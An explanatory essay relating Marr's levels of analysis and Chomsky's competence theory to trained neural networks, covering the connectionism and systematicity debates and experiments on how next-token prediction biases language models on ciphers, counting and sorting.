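# Understanding what a trained neural network has learned: investigation after training and theory worked out in advance

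## Two ways to find out what a system knows

A neural network is a computer system made of many simple units, joined by connections of different strengths. An automatic procedure called training adjusts these strengths over many examples until the network's answers are good enough, so nobody writes out the rules the network follows. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks with billions of adjustable strengths. Their makers know the training procedure and can read every number it produced, but they mostly cannot explain how the finished network gets from a question to an answer. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, call this problem unfamiliar to computer scientists but very familiar to cognitive scientists, who have spent some seventy years trying to work out how minds operate.

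Theorists in classical cognitive science preferred to start with the task. They worked out what any system must know or compute to perform it, and only then asked how a brain or a machine might do that. This approach is theory-first, and the abstract account it starts with is a competence theory. People who study trained networks usually take an investigation-first approach, in which they train a network until it performs the task and then examine its internals to find out how. Most of the vocabulary of the theory-first approach comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky and the neuroscientist David Marr.

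### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so recordings of it show competence only indirectly. For Chomsky, linguistic theory describes an idealised speaker who knows the language perfectly and has no trouble with memory or attention. The description is a grammar, a set of explicit rules that assigns a structure to each of the language's infinitely many sentences.

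Chomsky's examples show why the distinction is useful. Most English speakers stumble over "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". The phrase uses only the ordinary rule for relative clauses, with one clause placed inside another, and a rule that excluded it would also exclude many acceptable phrases. Chomsky attributed the difficulty to memory. A listener with limited memory can follow any number of clauses added one after another at the end of a sentence, but clauses nested inside one another soon exceed that memory. He also thought the difficulty was worse when the inner clause was of the same type as the outer one, which limited memory alone does not predict. So he guessed that a listener has a separate procedure for each type of phrase and cannot easily restart one that is still running. He could reach this hypothesis about the listener's machinery only because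 he already had an account of what a perfect listener would do.

He also warned that a grammar is not a model of a speaker. If the rules derive a sentence in seven steps, it does not follow that anybody goes through seven mental steps. The same warning applies to networks.

### Marr's three levels

In 1969 Marr published a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in learning movements. It left him dissatisfied because, even if it was right, it did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) concluded that brain research lacked an analysis of the tasks the brain performs. He proposed that fully understanding any information-processing machine requires explanations at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

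The computational level concerns what the machine does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not affect the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Buying an item and then returning it should leave the customer where they began. Marr says that these conditions define addition, although arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 and 5 make 2, also meets them. A further rule, that another priced item always raises the bill, excludes clock arithmetic. We can work out what the register should compute before opening it.

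The algorithmic level covers the representation of the numbers and the steps that transform them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some facts easy to see and others harder. Powers of ten are obvious in Arabic numerals and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. With Arabic numerals, the usual algorithm adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a column exceeds 9. The implementation level covers the physical parts. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the wires and transistors in the register.

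Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, and his own research gives an example. He and Tomaso Poggio devised an algorithm for judging depth from two eyes, but experiments on human vision convinced them that the brain does not use it. They wrote a different algorithm and kept the same computational theory. Marr also gave the top level priority, comparing studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. He considered Chomsky's grammar a computational theory in this sense, and thought that critics who complained that nobody could run it on a computer had confused formulating a theory with finding an algorithm for it.

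A weakness of this approach is that when people fail to behave as a competence theory predicts, its defenders can always blame performance. Cooper and Peebles (2015), in *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, illustrate this with a 2003 experiment by Cooper, Yule and Fox, in which volunteers learned to diagnose virtual patients from their symptoms. The experimenters compared three different kinds of model with the volunteers' choices. Once each model had suitable biases or memory limits, all three reproduced the main effects. The experimenters could not choose between the models from behaviour alone, which is a good reason to look inside the system.

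### What a neural network is made of

Connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units that learn from examples, gave researchers a system they could look inside. In *Connectionist models of cognition*, Thomas and McClelland describe processing as patterns of activation across the units, and knowledge as stored in the strengths of the connections, called weights. Training sets the weights, while the activations are numbers the network computes afresh for each input.

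The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* sets out the simple arithmetic involved. One unit's influence on another is its activation times the weight of the connection between them. The receiving unit adds up these influences and passes the total through an activation function. If that function is a threshold at 0.65, a total of 0.7 switches the unit fully on and a total of 0.2 leaves it off. Other functions rise smoothly with the total. Units are usually arranged in an input layer, an output layer and, between them, hidden layers whose activations nobody specifies in advance.

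Hinton explains training with handwritten digits. An array of 256 sensors records where there is ink, and ten output units stand for the ten digits. One shows the network an image, compares the ten outputs with the desired ones, and changes each weight so as to bring them closer. For a weight that leads straight to an output unit, a simple rule does this:

change in weight = learning rate × (desired activation − actual activation) × activation of the sending unit

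A hidden unit has no desired activation, so the rule does not apply to it. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made famous a more general rule, backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through the layers to work out how much each hidden unit contributed to it. Training this way is a form of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest.

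Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token's position. Every layer adds to this vector and does not replace it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard update, which in words is:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

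Attention brings in information from the same and earlier positions, while the feed-forward part works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the network turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. The running vector is called the residual stream, a term that later papers trace to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It matters to investigators because, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out, it is the only channel through which one layer can pass information to a later one.

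### Adding numbers from both ends

Suppose the task is to add two binary digits. The theorist writes down the rules: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 0 = 1, and 1 + 1 = 10, where the last sum means writing 0 and carrying 1. The carry is therefore 1 when both inputs are 1, and the written digit is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that simple threshold units can compute logical rules like these. A single unit computes the carry if both inputs connect to it with weights of 1 and its threshold is 1.5. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that no choice of weights running directly from inputs to output will produce the written digit, so the theorist must add a hidden layer, which can be designed in more than one way. In one design, one hidden unit comes on when at least one input is 1, another comes on when both are, and the output unit subtracts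 the second from the first. In another design, one hidden unit comes on when only the first input is 1, the other comes on when only the second input is 1, and the output unit comes on if either hidden unit does.

| Sum | Written digit | Carry | Hidden units, first design (at least one, both) | Hidden units, second design (first only, second only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
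| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 + 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both designs are correct, and the theorist knows why each works from having built it. Theorists can also design transformers this way on paper. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes constructions in which each layer writes only to parts of the residual stream that are still zero, so the network reads like a short program in which every line sets a new variable.

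The investigator instead takes a network with random weights, shows it sums of, say, two-digit numbers with their answers, and lets gradient descent run until errors are rare. The training procedure doesn't specify carrying or make the layers write their results as tidily as they do in the design on paper. The network may have learned a version of the schoolchild's method, or it may have memorised a table of answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that networks with many hidden units, relative to the variety in their examples, tend to memorise. The investigator can check for this by testing the network on sums she held back from training.

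The two designs in the table always give the same answers, so testing answers cannot distinguish them. Their hidden units differ, though, because the first design produces the same hidden pattern for 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, while the second produces different patterns. An investigator who has the theorist's table knows to compare those two cases. Without it, she might record activations for weeks before thinking to do so. However, the network may use a method that no one has listed, as researchers found when they analyzed networks trained on clock arithmetic.

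An investigator needs a little theory even to say that a network adds. In *Marr's Three Levels*, McClamrock (1991) observes that a device that goes wrong only on astronomically large numbers still counts as an adder, while one that goes wrong on anything above 7 probably does not. He thinks there is no general answer to where the line between them falls. Calling some outputs errors also means comparing them with a rule that came from outside the network.

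### Why reading every weight is not enough

An investigator with full access to a trained network can inspect every weight, record every activation and run the same input a thousand times, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Outsiders often can't study a company's leading model this way because its weights are private. Even with full access, patience may not be enough to find out what a network has learned.

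Marr thought that someone recording single elements inside an ordinary computer would be unlikely to discover what a given element is doing, even though the computer's wiring diagram is available to anyone. McClamrock explains that the lowest level has far too much detail, and the details that stand out may be the wrong ones. Someone who thought the heart's function was to make noise would carefully measure the resonance of its chambers, and someone who thought a computer was a radio transmitter would study the bursts of high-frequency noise from its transistors and ignore the voltages that stand for 0 and 1. Function also depends on context. When a processor copies a number from one place to another, the same physical event may set the carry digit of a sum at one point in a program and add a letter to a line of text at another.

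Trained networks make this harder in two ways. A hidden unit often helps process many kinds of input and has no single property that it alone detects. And the same network, retrained from different random weights, will often do the task equally well with very different individual weights, even though its hidden activations group the inputs in similar ways. Much of a complete printout of the weights therefore depends on the random starting weights, and the printout doesn't show which parts do.

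Weights without a theory are opaque, which is a reason to work out the theory first, as Marr recommended. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, the neuroscientist Pillow (2024) argues that this order has worked mainly on easy problems. One success was explaining how sounds can be located. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit of delay lines that could turn the tiny difference between a sound's arrival times at the two ears into a direction, long before anyone had evidence of such circuits in animals. For object recognition, Pillow says, it is hard even to state the computational problem usefully, and systems that learn from large datasets have overtaken the methods Marr derived from his theory of vision. The record on vision supports his argument, and nobody has a list of conditions that define "contains a cat" as neatly as the shopper's conditions define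 a bill.

Unlike a brain, a trained network has an explicit objective. Ku and colleagues build on this difference, since people wrote down what training was to optimise and the theorist therefore has a firm place to start. It is less clear how much the theorist can work out from there. A language model's basic objective is to predict the next token, and it makes no reference to numbers. If the model can add, that is because sums occur in its training text and adding them helps with the prediction. Whether it then contains anything like the theory of addition is a separate question. On the usual connectionist view, which Andy Clark discusses in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990), a competence theory describes an idealised part of what the network does, but the network does not use that theory as knowledge.

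A network's designers also shape what it learns before training begins. If they feed it 37 as a 3 followed by a 7, they have already chosen base ten, and the number of hidden units they set makes memorising easier or harder. So there are three questions to ask about a trained network, whether it adds two digits or writes essays: what a theorist could have predicted about it from the task alone, what an investigator can establish by examining it and with what tests, and how much its designers built in before training.

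## How a competence theory might relate to a trained network

A network may give exactly the answers that a competence theory prescribes without producing them in the way the theory describes. In *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, Clark considered three ways a competence theory and a network might be related. He took a competence theory to describe the structure of a solution as well as the right answers, and many different algorithms can share that structure. "Add each column and carry what is left over" is one such theory. It rules out looking sums up in a table, but allows a program to work out the carries either all in advance or one at a time.

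On the classical account, processing depends on knowledge of the theory. If the knowledge is explicit, the system stores the rules and consults them. Tacit knowledge is harder to define, but one workable reading is that a single part of the mechanism carries out the rule in every case the rule covers, without consulting a written version of it. The hand-built carry unit with a threshold of 1.5 would qualify if a larger network used it for every column. *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate*, a dissertation, argues that networks can have explicit rules, contrary to common opinion, but cannot implement a certain kind of tacit rule.

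Clark calls another account Newtonian and attributes it to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. In this account, which is the usual connectionist view, the theory describes the network's idealised behaviour but plays no part in producing it. In the same way, Newton's laws predict the path of a thrown ball very accurately, although the particles in the ball follow quantum mechanics. Quantum mechanics explains why Newton's laws work so well for balls and fail for electrons.

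Clark contrasts this with a "rogue" account, in which one of two systems, or one of two aspects of a single system, embodies the knowledge in the theory. This may be true of someone who can do long addition on paper and can also sense at a glance that a bill is too high. The theory of addition would then be literally true of one part of her and only roughly true of the other.

### A network that answers questions about a circuit

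Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, set out to replace the assumption that skilled intuition works by unconsciously applying rules to symbols that mean much the same as the words people consciously use. He thought that programs built on this assumption were too brittle, that writing down common sense as rules was impractical, and that the assumption had given no insight into how brains represent knowledge. In his alternative, a concept is a pattern of activation over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

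Zenon Pylyshyn, a defender of the classical view, suggested in a debate that one could find a network's representation of coffee by subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. Smolensky tried this on an imagined set of features. The remainder includes hot liquid and a burnt odour, but also brown liquid touching porcelain. Starting from a can of coffee, or a man with coffee, gives a different remainder. A network of Smolensky's kind has a family of similar patterns for coffee, each shaped by its context, instead of the single symbol that a classical program uses everywhere.

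He and a colleague, Riley, also built a network that answers questions about one simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the current when a resistance goes up. Some units represent whether each quantity has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Other units, which he calls knowledge atoms, each represent a combination of changes that the laws of circuits allow. Ohm's law, which makes voltage equal to current times resistance, allows 13 of the 27 possible combinations of changes in those three quantities. No single unit represents the law. The network updates its units hundreds of times, until it settles into a state that fits both the question and the allowed combinations as well as possible.

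If the voltage is unchanged and the resistance has risen, the only allowed combination is the one in which the current falls. Smolensky could prove that, given unlimited time, the network always answers a well-posed question correctly, so the laws of circuits describe its competence exactly. The description fails under other conditions. A network with too little time may settle on a wrong answer. If the question mentions only a rise in resistance, Ohm's law still allows five of the 13 combinations, but the network settles on one anyway. If the question contradicts the laws, the network finds a state that satisfies as many of them as possible, whereas a strictly logical program can deduce anything from a contradiction.

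So a network can stand in the Newtonian relation to a theory. The example is weak evidence that trained networks do, because Riley and Smolensky built in the allowed combinations from physics instead of having the network learn them.

### Telling the accounts apart

The three accounts give an investigator different things to expect.

| | Classical | Newtonian | Rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Slips in applying correct rules, such as a dropped carry, and more of them as memory fills up | Graded departures from the rules, worst when time is short or the problem is ill-posed | Two patterns of error, depending on which system produced the answer |
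| Generalisation | To every case the rules cover, as far as memory allows | Good near familiar cases, and rule-like only where the learned constraints happen to agree with the rules | Rule-like when the rule-using system is in charge, and based on similarity otherwise |
| Inside | One reusable part or state for each element of the theory | Overlapping patterns that vary with context and match the theory approximately | A separable part, or a separable way of operating, that matches the theory |

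Ordinary test questions do little to distinguish a network from a rule-based program. When Smolensky grouped the circuit network's small updates into larger decisions, the decisions came in essentially the same order as the steps of a rule-based program. Odd questions are more useful, but a classical modeller can adjust a program by hand, for instance by giving each rule a numerical strength, so that it also degrades gracefully.

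Time pressure is a better test of the rogue account. *Letting structure emerge* (McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which people learned which events predicted which others. When the task came with a story about causes and people had ample time to make predictions, they drew the correct inferences. When the events followed the same statistics but called for very fast responses, people seemed to learn by something like simple weight adjustment. This result fits the rogue account well. McClelland and colleagues use it to show that analysing the task alone misses the mechanism, since the ideal solution is the same in both versions.

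Smolensky allowed for something close to two systems. He argued that a network that could process language could store verbal rules as patterns of activation, retrieve them one at a time and follow them. With practice, its connections would learn to do the task directly, before it could retrieve the first rule. In 1988 nobody could build such a network. Language models now do something similar when they write out the steps of a calculation before answering, and the same model can often answer without the steps. A theory of column addition might closely match the written steps but bear little resemblance to how the model computes an immediate answer.

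The most direct evidence comes from altering the network's internal states. An investigator who thinks she has found the state that represents the carry can alter it and check whether the next digit changes as the theory predicts. On the classical account, the same alteration should work in every column and for numbers of any length the network can handle. On the Newtonian account, it should work in typical cases and less well in unusual ones. On the rogue account, she should be able to disable the rule-like part without losing the network's rough, quick answers.

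Even these results could leave room for argument, because the classical and Newtonian accounts differ partly in how closely the theory fits the network, and nobody has fixed how close is close enough. The voltages in a digital computer also vary continuously and only approximate 0 and 1, yet nobody denies that the computer runs its program. McClelland (1988), in *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence*, acknowledges that one could build a conventional computer out of connectionist units. If "two aspects of a single system" can mean any mixture of rule-like and other behaviour, almost no finding would count against the rogue account.

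### Clark's objection to starting with symbols

Clark thought that connectionism threatened the theory-first method as well as particular theories. In *Dealing in Futures*, he wrote that using a symbolic competence theory as both the starting point and the explanatory core of cognitive science embodies "illegitimate assumptions". A theorist who writes the theory in symbols and then looks for the processes that use it assumes that the system represents the task in units like the theorist's own. Clark expected many inner representations to be alien to everyday concepts and specific to one part of the system. He also wanted cognitive science to explain how representations arise, which a theory that begins with a fixed stock of them cannot do.

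McClelland and colleagues give examples of the harm this can do. In one, a baby of eight to ten months repeatedly finds a toy under one lid, then watches someone hide it under another, and often still reaches for the first lid. The traditional explanation is a gap in competence: the baby does not yet believe that objects exist independently of its own actions. McClelland and colleagues favour a model in which the memory of earlier reaches competes with the sight of the toy being hidden. Using this model, experimenters can make the error appear or disappear by changing the delay before the baby reaches or by making the lids more eye-catching. They can also get babies to reach back to the first lid when there is no toy. We would not expect these results if the babies' error came from a missing belief about objects.

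Units of language raise a similar problem. A theory of speech may treat the sound "t" as either present or absent, but speakers pronounce almost no "t" in "softly" and a somewhat stronger one in "swiftly". An investigator who searches a network for a unit that is on for "t" and off otherwise may find nothing, even if the network handles both words well.

These cases count against assuming that a theory's parts must exist in the system. They are a weaker objection to using the theory to decide what to test, because an investigator can report that she looked for a part and did not find it. Connectionists relied on earlier theories too. Smolensky notes that when they built language models in the 1980s, including the well-known past-tense network, they usually took the input and output features from existing analyses of language. The choice of features largely determined how the networks generalised.

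### The argument from systematicity

The classical side replied by appealing to what philosophers call systematicity, an argument that did not depend on errors or on looking inside. People who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, quotes Clark's general statement that if a thinker can think that A is F and that B is G, she can also think that A is G and that B is F.

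In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a classical system has this property by construction. It combines separate symbols into thoughts by general rules, so if it can build one arrangement it can build the other. A traditional network doesn't guarantee this, because one could design a network that represents one arrangement but not the other. A connectionist therefore has to explain why human minds are not like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the usual arguments for connectionism make sense only if it is an account of how the brain implements a classical architecture.

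Smolensky rejected the conclusion. A network that merely implemented a symbolic program would match the program exactly, and he thought the programs in question only approximate what intuition does. He also thought the argument applied only to networks with a separate unit for each whole item. He seems right that patterns spread over many units have parts, as when part of the pattern for a cup of coffee represents the coffee. But the argument was about whether a network can recombine parts freely, and having parts does not ensure that.

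Clark replied that systematicity might be acquired. A basic network could become systematic by learning a systematic public language, without needing a classical architecture. He conceded that "a 'might' is not a proof". He also pointed out that Fodor himself despaired of any classical explanation of how people use everything they know to assess a new belief, a task that suits networks. Clark judged the contest a standoff at best.

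Later evidence has been more favourable to Clark. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) report in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that newer architectures did not solve the problem by themselves, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalise systematically. Meta-learning helped by giving networks practice at generalising. A network works through many small learning problems, each with a few examples to learn from and some new cases, which may combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. Training adjusts the weights to improve performance on the new cases. Even small networks trained this way infer and combine rules more as people do. They also match the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models do, because people use shortcuts as well as rules. Large language models combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared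 together in their training text, for example by writing a proof in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes.

Griffiths and colleagues still saw lapses in systematic behavior in 2025. Misspellings or a change of tone could lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request, which is closer to the piecemeal cognition that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. Networks may become systematic by learning from systematic material such as human language. But human languages are presumably systematic because human minds made them so, in which case exposure to language cannot fully explain why people think systematically.

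### Whether Marr's top level is competence

Griffiths and colleagues try to settle the dispute with Marr's levels, but it is unclear whether a theory at Marr's computational level is a competence theory. Marr thought Chomsky's grammar was a computational-level theory. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on a philosophy blog, disagrees. According to the post, Marr's top level specifies only which output goes with which input, while Chomsky's competence also includes idealised rules for getting from one to the other. Two grammars may allow exactly the same sentences but build them differently. Such grammars are different theories of competence, but they are the same theory at Marr's level if that level concerns only which sentences are allowed.

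In a comment on the post, Basileios Kroustallis objects that Marr's top level includes more than a mapping. Marr's theory of vision uses facts about the physical world, such as the continuity of surfaces in space, and Marr tries to prove that these constraints are necessary and sufficient for the task. The cash register example supports Kroustallis, since the shopper's conditions explain why the machine should add. But those conditions do not specify columns or carrying, so the post is right that a theory can be complete at Marr's top level and still lack the structure that Clark expects of a competence theory. Evidence that a network solves the problem described at that level is therefore not by itself evidence for the classical account.

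Idealisation causes a further difficulty. If the function at Marr's top level belongs to an ideal speaker who never runs out of memory, no real speaker uses an algorithm that computes it perfectly. Franks (1995), in *On Explanation in the Cognitive Sciences*, argued that explanation through the three levels often fails for competence theories. Patterson replied that competence and performance are separate systems and that neither involves idealisation, a position that resembles the rogue account. Franks (1999), in *Idealizations, competence and explanation*, answered that idealisation is inherent in competence explanations. Chomsky's own definition favours Franks's view because it refers to an ideal speaker.

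### Symbols for the problem, a network for the mechanism

Griffiths and colleagues propose that symbolic theories are right at the computational level and networks at the algorithmic level. A grammar or a logic describes the problem a mind or network has to solve, and the mechanism approximates the solution. They argue that behaviour can no longer show that the mechanism is symbolic, because networks now behave in ways that people once took as proof of symbols. For example, about 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had grammatical structures found in no sentence in its training set.

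Fodor and Pylyshyn defended symbols as part of the mechanism, but Griffiths and colleagues give them a secure place only in the description of the problem, so this does not restore the classical view. Griffiths and colleagues expect networks to approximate symbolic systems extremely well but not perfectly, which is very close to what Smolensky said.

A competence theory has a firmer standing than the comparison with Newton suggests. Newton's laws are strictly false of the ball, but the rules of addition remain true when a network gets a sum wrong, because they are about numbers. Similarly, in Smolensky's example, Ohm's law is true of the circuit and only approximately true of the network that answers questions about it. The theory also helps explain what a trained network computes. Networks that learn from correct sums come to approximate addition, and the same networks would have come to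 approximate clock arithmetic if their examples had followed its rules. Smolensky could accept this, since he denied only that the network embodies the theory, and he defined a network's task by the environment it has to predict.

The proposal works best for arithmetic and programming languages, where people wrote the rules down and the training examples follow them. Griffiths and colleagues also count natural language among the symbolic systems that networks learn to approximate. That is much more contentious, because McClelland and colleagues hold that words, syllables and grammatical rules are only useful approximations to language itself. If they are right, the symbolic theory of language is approximate even at the computational level, and Smolensky's position holds for language without amendment.

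Griffiths and colleagues do not rule out the classical account of the mechanism. They say that networks might implement traditional symbolic systems, or might differ so much that cognitive scientists should drop symbols, and they expect the truth to be somewhere in between. The answer may well vary from task to task. If an investigator found that a network reused one carry state in every column, the classical account would be right about how that network adds, regardless of how it handles grammar.

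## Predictions derived from the training task

Marr could work out what a cash register should compute from what shoppers expect of it. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to those expectations is the training objective, next-token prediction. Several groups have started from an objective of this kind and worked out what a system that met it should do or keep track of, before examining a trained network. Predictions about behaviour are easier to test, because this requires only asking the model questions and checking its answers. Predictions about internal states are much more exact, but the best evidence for them comes from small networks trained on artificial sequences.

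### Why a next-word predictor should favour probable answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies a way of thinking from biology to language models. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on stored food. Anyone who knew what problem each bird has to solve could have guessed this. Biologists also expect trouble when an animal uses its body for something it did not evolve to do, and some blame human back pain on a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. Autoregression is next-word prediction, the task the models are trained on, and the "embers" are the traces it leaves when people use a model for another task, such as decoding a cipher.

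The argument uses Bayes' rule. Call the prompt the input and its continuation the output. A good predictor should choose the output that is most probable given the input, and for a fixed input

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, which measures how well an output fits this particular input. The second is the prior, which measures how common the output is in text generally. In a cipher such as rot-13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, the likelihood alone should determine the output, because only one message fits a given ciphertext. Every other message has a likelihood of zero, so the product is zero however large the prior. But a network that learned from examples is unlikely to have every likelihood exactly right. If it gives a wrong message even a small likelihood, a large prior can make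 that message score higher than the correct one.

Suppose a word in the ciphertext decodes to "chanted", and a network assigns that ciphertext a likelihood of 0.9 given "chanted" and, mistakenly, 0.05 given "changed". If "changed" is 100 times as probable in that place in the sentence, multiplying each likelihood by the word's relative probability gives a ratio of 0.9 to 5, so the network prefers the wrong word by more than five to one. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, made this kind of mistake when it turned a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons" into one about names that were changed.

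The same reasoning predicts more errors where the likelihoods are noisier, as they should be for rare tasks, because the network has seen fewer examples of them. Rare inputs could also make the likelihoods noisier, but networks usually perform well on new inputs that resemble those seen in training. So McCoy and colleagues predicted that accuracy would rise with the probability of the answer and the frequency of the task, and less reliably with the probability of the input.

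They did not claim that a language model computes a prior and a likelihood. The derivation belongs to Marr's computational level, and a network could show the same bias without splitting the problem into those two parts. The prediction also depends on an assumption from outside the task, that the network falls short of an ideal decoder, which would have no such bias in a cipher. The prediction gives the direction of the errors but not how many there will be.

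### Ciphers, counting and sorting

To vary the probability of the answer, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from an online news service and had another language model replace some of the words with unlikely ones. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became a sentence about dogs climbing a jungle. They then shuffled the words of each altered sentence, and asked models to recover all three kinds of sentence from a scrambled or enciphered version. For acronyms, they compared common words with rare ones.

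| Task given to GPT-4 | Accuracy, most probable answers | Accuracy, least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Decode Pig Latin (first consonants moved to the end of the word, plus "ay") | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

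The biggest drop, on the article-swapping task, is also the hardest to interpret because the input and output contain the same words in nearly the same order. An improbable output therefore almost always comes with an improbable input. McCoy and colleagues needed further experiments to attribute the drop mainly to the output's low probability.

Counting gives a cleaner case. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. The original experiment used 30 lists of each length, so GPT-4 was right on about 29 of the longer lists and five of the shorter ones. Difficulty cannot explain the difference, because the lists of 29 are shorter, but people write "30" more often than "29". For lists of one to 100 characters, McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 with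 how often the number appears in text and 0.76 with its size. They also compared common numbers with the numbers one and two away on either side, which keeps the average size the same, and GPT-4 was still much more accurate on the common numbers.

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Some of its most striking results concern how common a task is. A cipher can shift the alphabet by 1 to 25 places, and a person who could undo one shift could presumably undo them all. Three shifts are much more common on the web than the rest: 1, which is the simplest; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, which people use in forums to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with each of those shifts and fewer than 3% with any other. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts,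 which suggests it had learned something more general, but its accuracy also peaked at 13.

GPT-4's mistakes on the rare shifts also fit the Bayesian account. Given a message about a university professor, shifted by 10, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" soliloquy. If a network has learned almost nothing about how the input constrains the output, its likelihoods are nearly flat, so its output depends mostly on the prior, which is high for famous quotations.

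GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82% accuracy) and descending order (80%), and the two orders are about equally common. With words, it scored 80% in alphabetical order but 32% in reverse alphabetical order, and web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often. The lower score on the rarer task is therefore not simply due to working backwards being harder.

The probability of the input mattered less than that of the output, as predicted. It had a large effect when the question was a public figure's date of birth, which a model can reliably give only if the date was in its training data. GPT-4 was right 99% of the time for the most-mentioned people and 23% for the least-mentioned. In counting, the effect was mostly tiny, and in two of four comparisons it was the opposite of the one predicted. Rot-13 allows a direct comparison of input with output, because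 shifting by 13 twice returns the original letter, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but encoded only 21%, a task in which the gibberish is the output rather than the input.

These experiments are good evidence that the frequencies of the training text shape a model's errors. They are weaker evidence about the role of next-word prediction in particular. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of a sentence, and that any statistical learner would probably be sensitive to the frequency of a task. People also find probable sentences easier to process. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are less affected than the models, but they did not run the same tests on people.

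### What later models show

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested whether the bias survives further training of a different kind. They gave some of the tests used on GPT-4 to the preview version of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a hidden chain of thought before answering. The model did much better than its predecessors, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable.

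In the initial tests, o1 almost closed the gap between common and rare tasks, but its accuracy was too high to reveal a bias, so McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list better in alphabetical than in reverse order. When messages were improbable, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. The researchers could also see how many tokens o1's hidden reasoning used, but not the reasoning itself. o1 used far more tokens to join the second letters of words than the first letters, even though it scored 99.9% on the rare version and 100% on the common one. For three of the five tasks, the two versions took about the same number of tokens.

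This pattern is consistent with a system shaped by two kinds of training. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability may influence o1 as it writes out its reasoning or as it chooses among possible lines of reasoning. It is hard to tell which, because the reasoning text is hidden.

In May 2026, Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked more than a hundred model variants to count a single repeated symbol in lists that grew longer until each model failed. Models typically counted perfectly up to some length and then failed suddenly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the true count exactly and then jumped to answers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, some of them far from the right number. Across all the models, the wrong answers clustered on multiples of 10 and 100. Versions that reason before answering often used several times as many tokens, yet could count little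 further than the ordinary versions, and sometimes not as far.

The round numbers look like an ember. If a model has lost count, its likelihoods are flat, and the prior should pull its answer towards numbers that people often write. But Dai and Fan did not set out to vary how common the right answer was, so this reading is an inference. If it is correct, the stronger models of 2026 show the effect only once they are past their counting limit, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 was already confusing 29 with 30.

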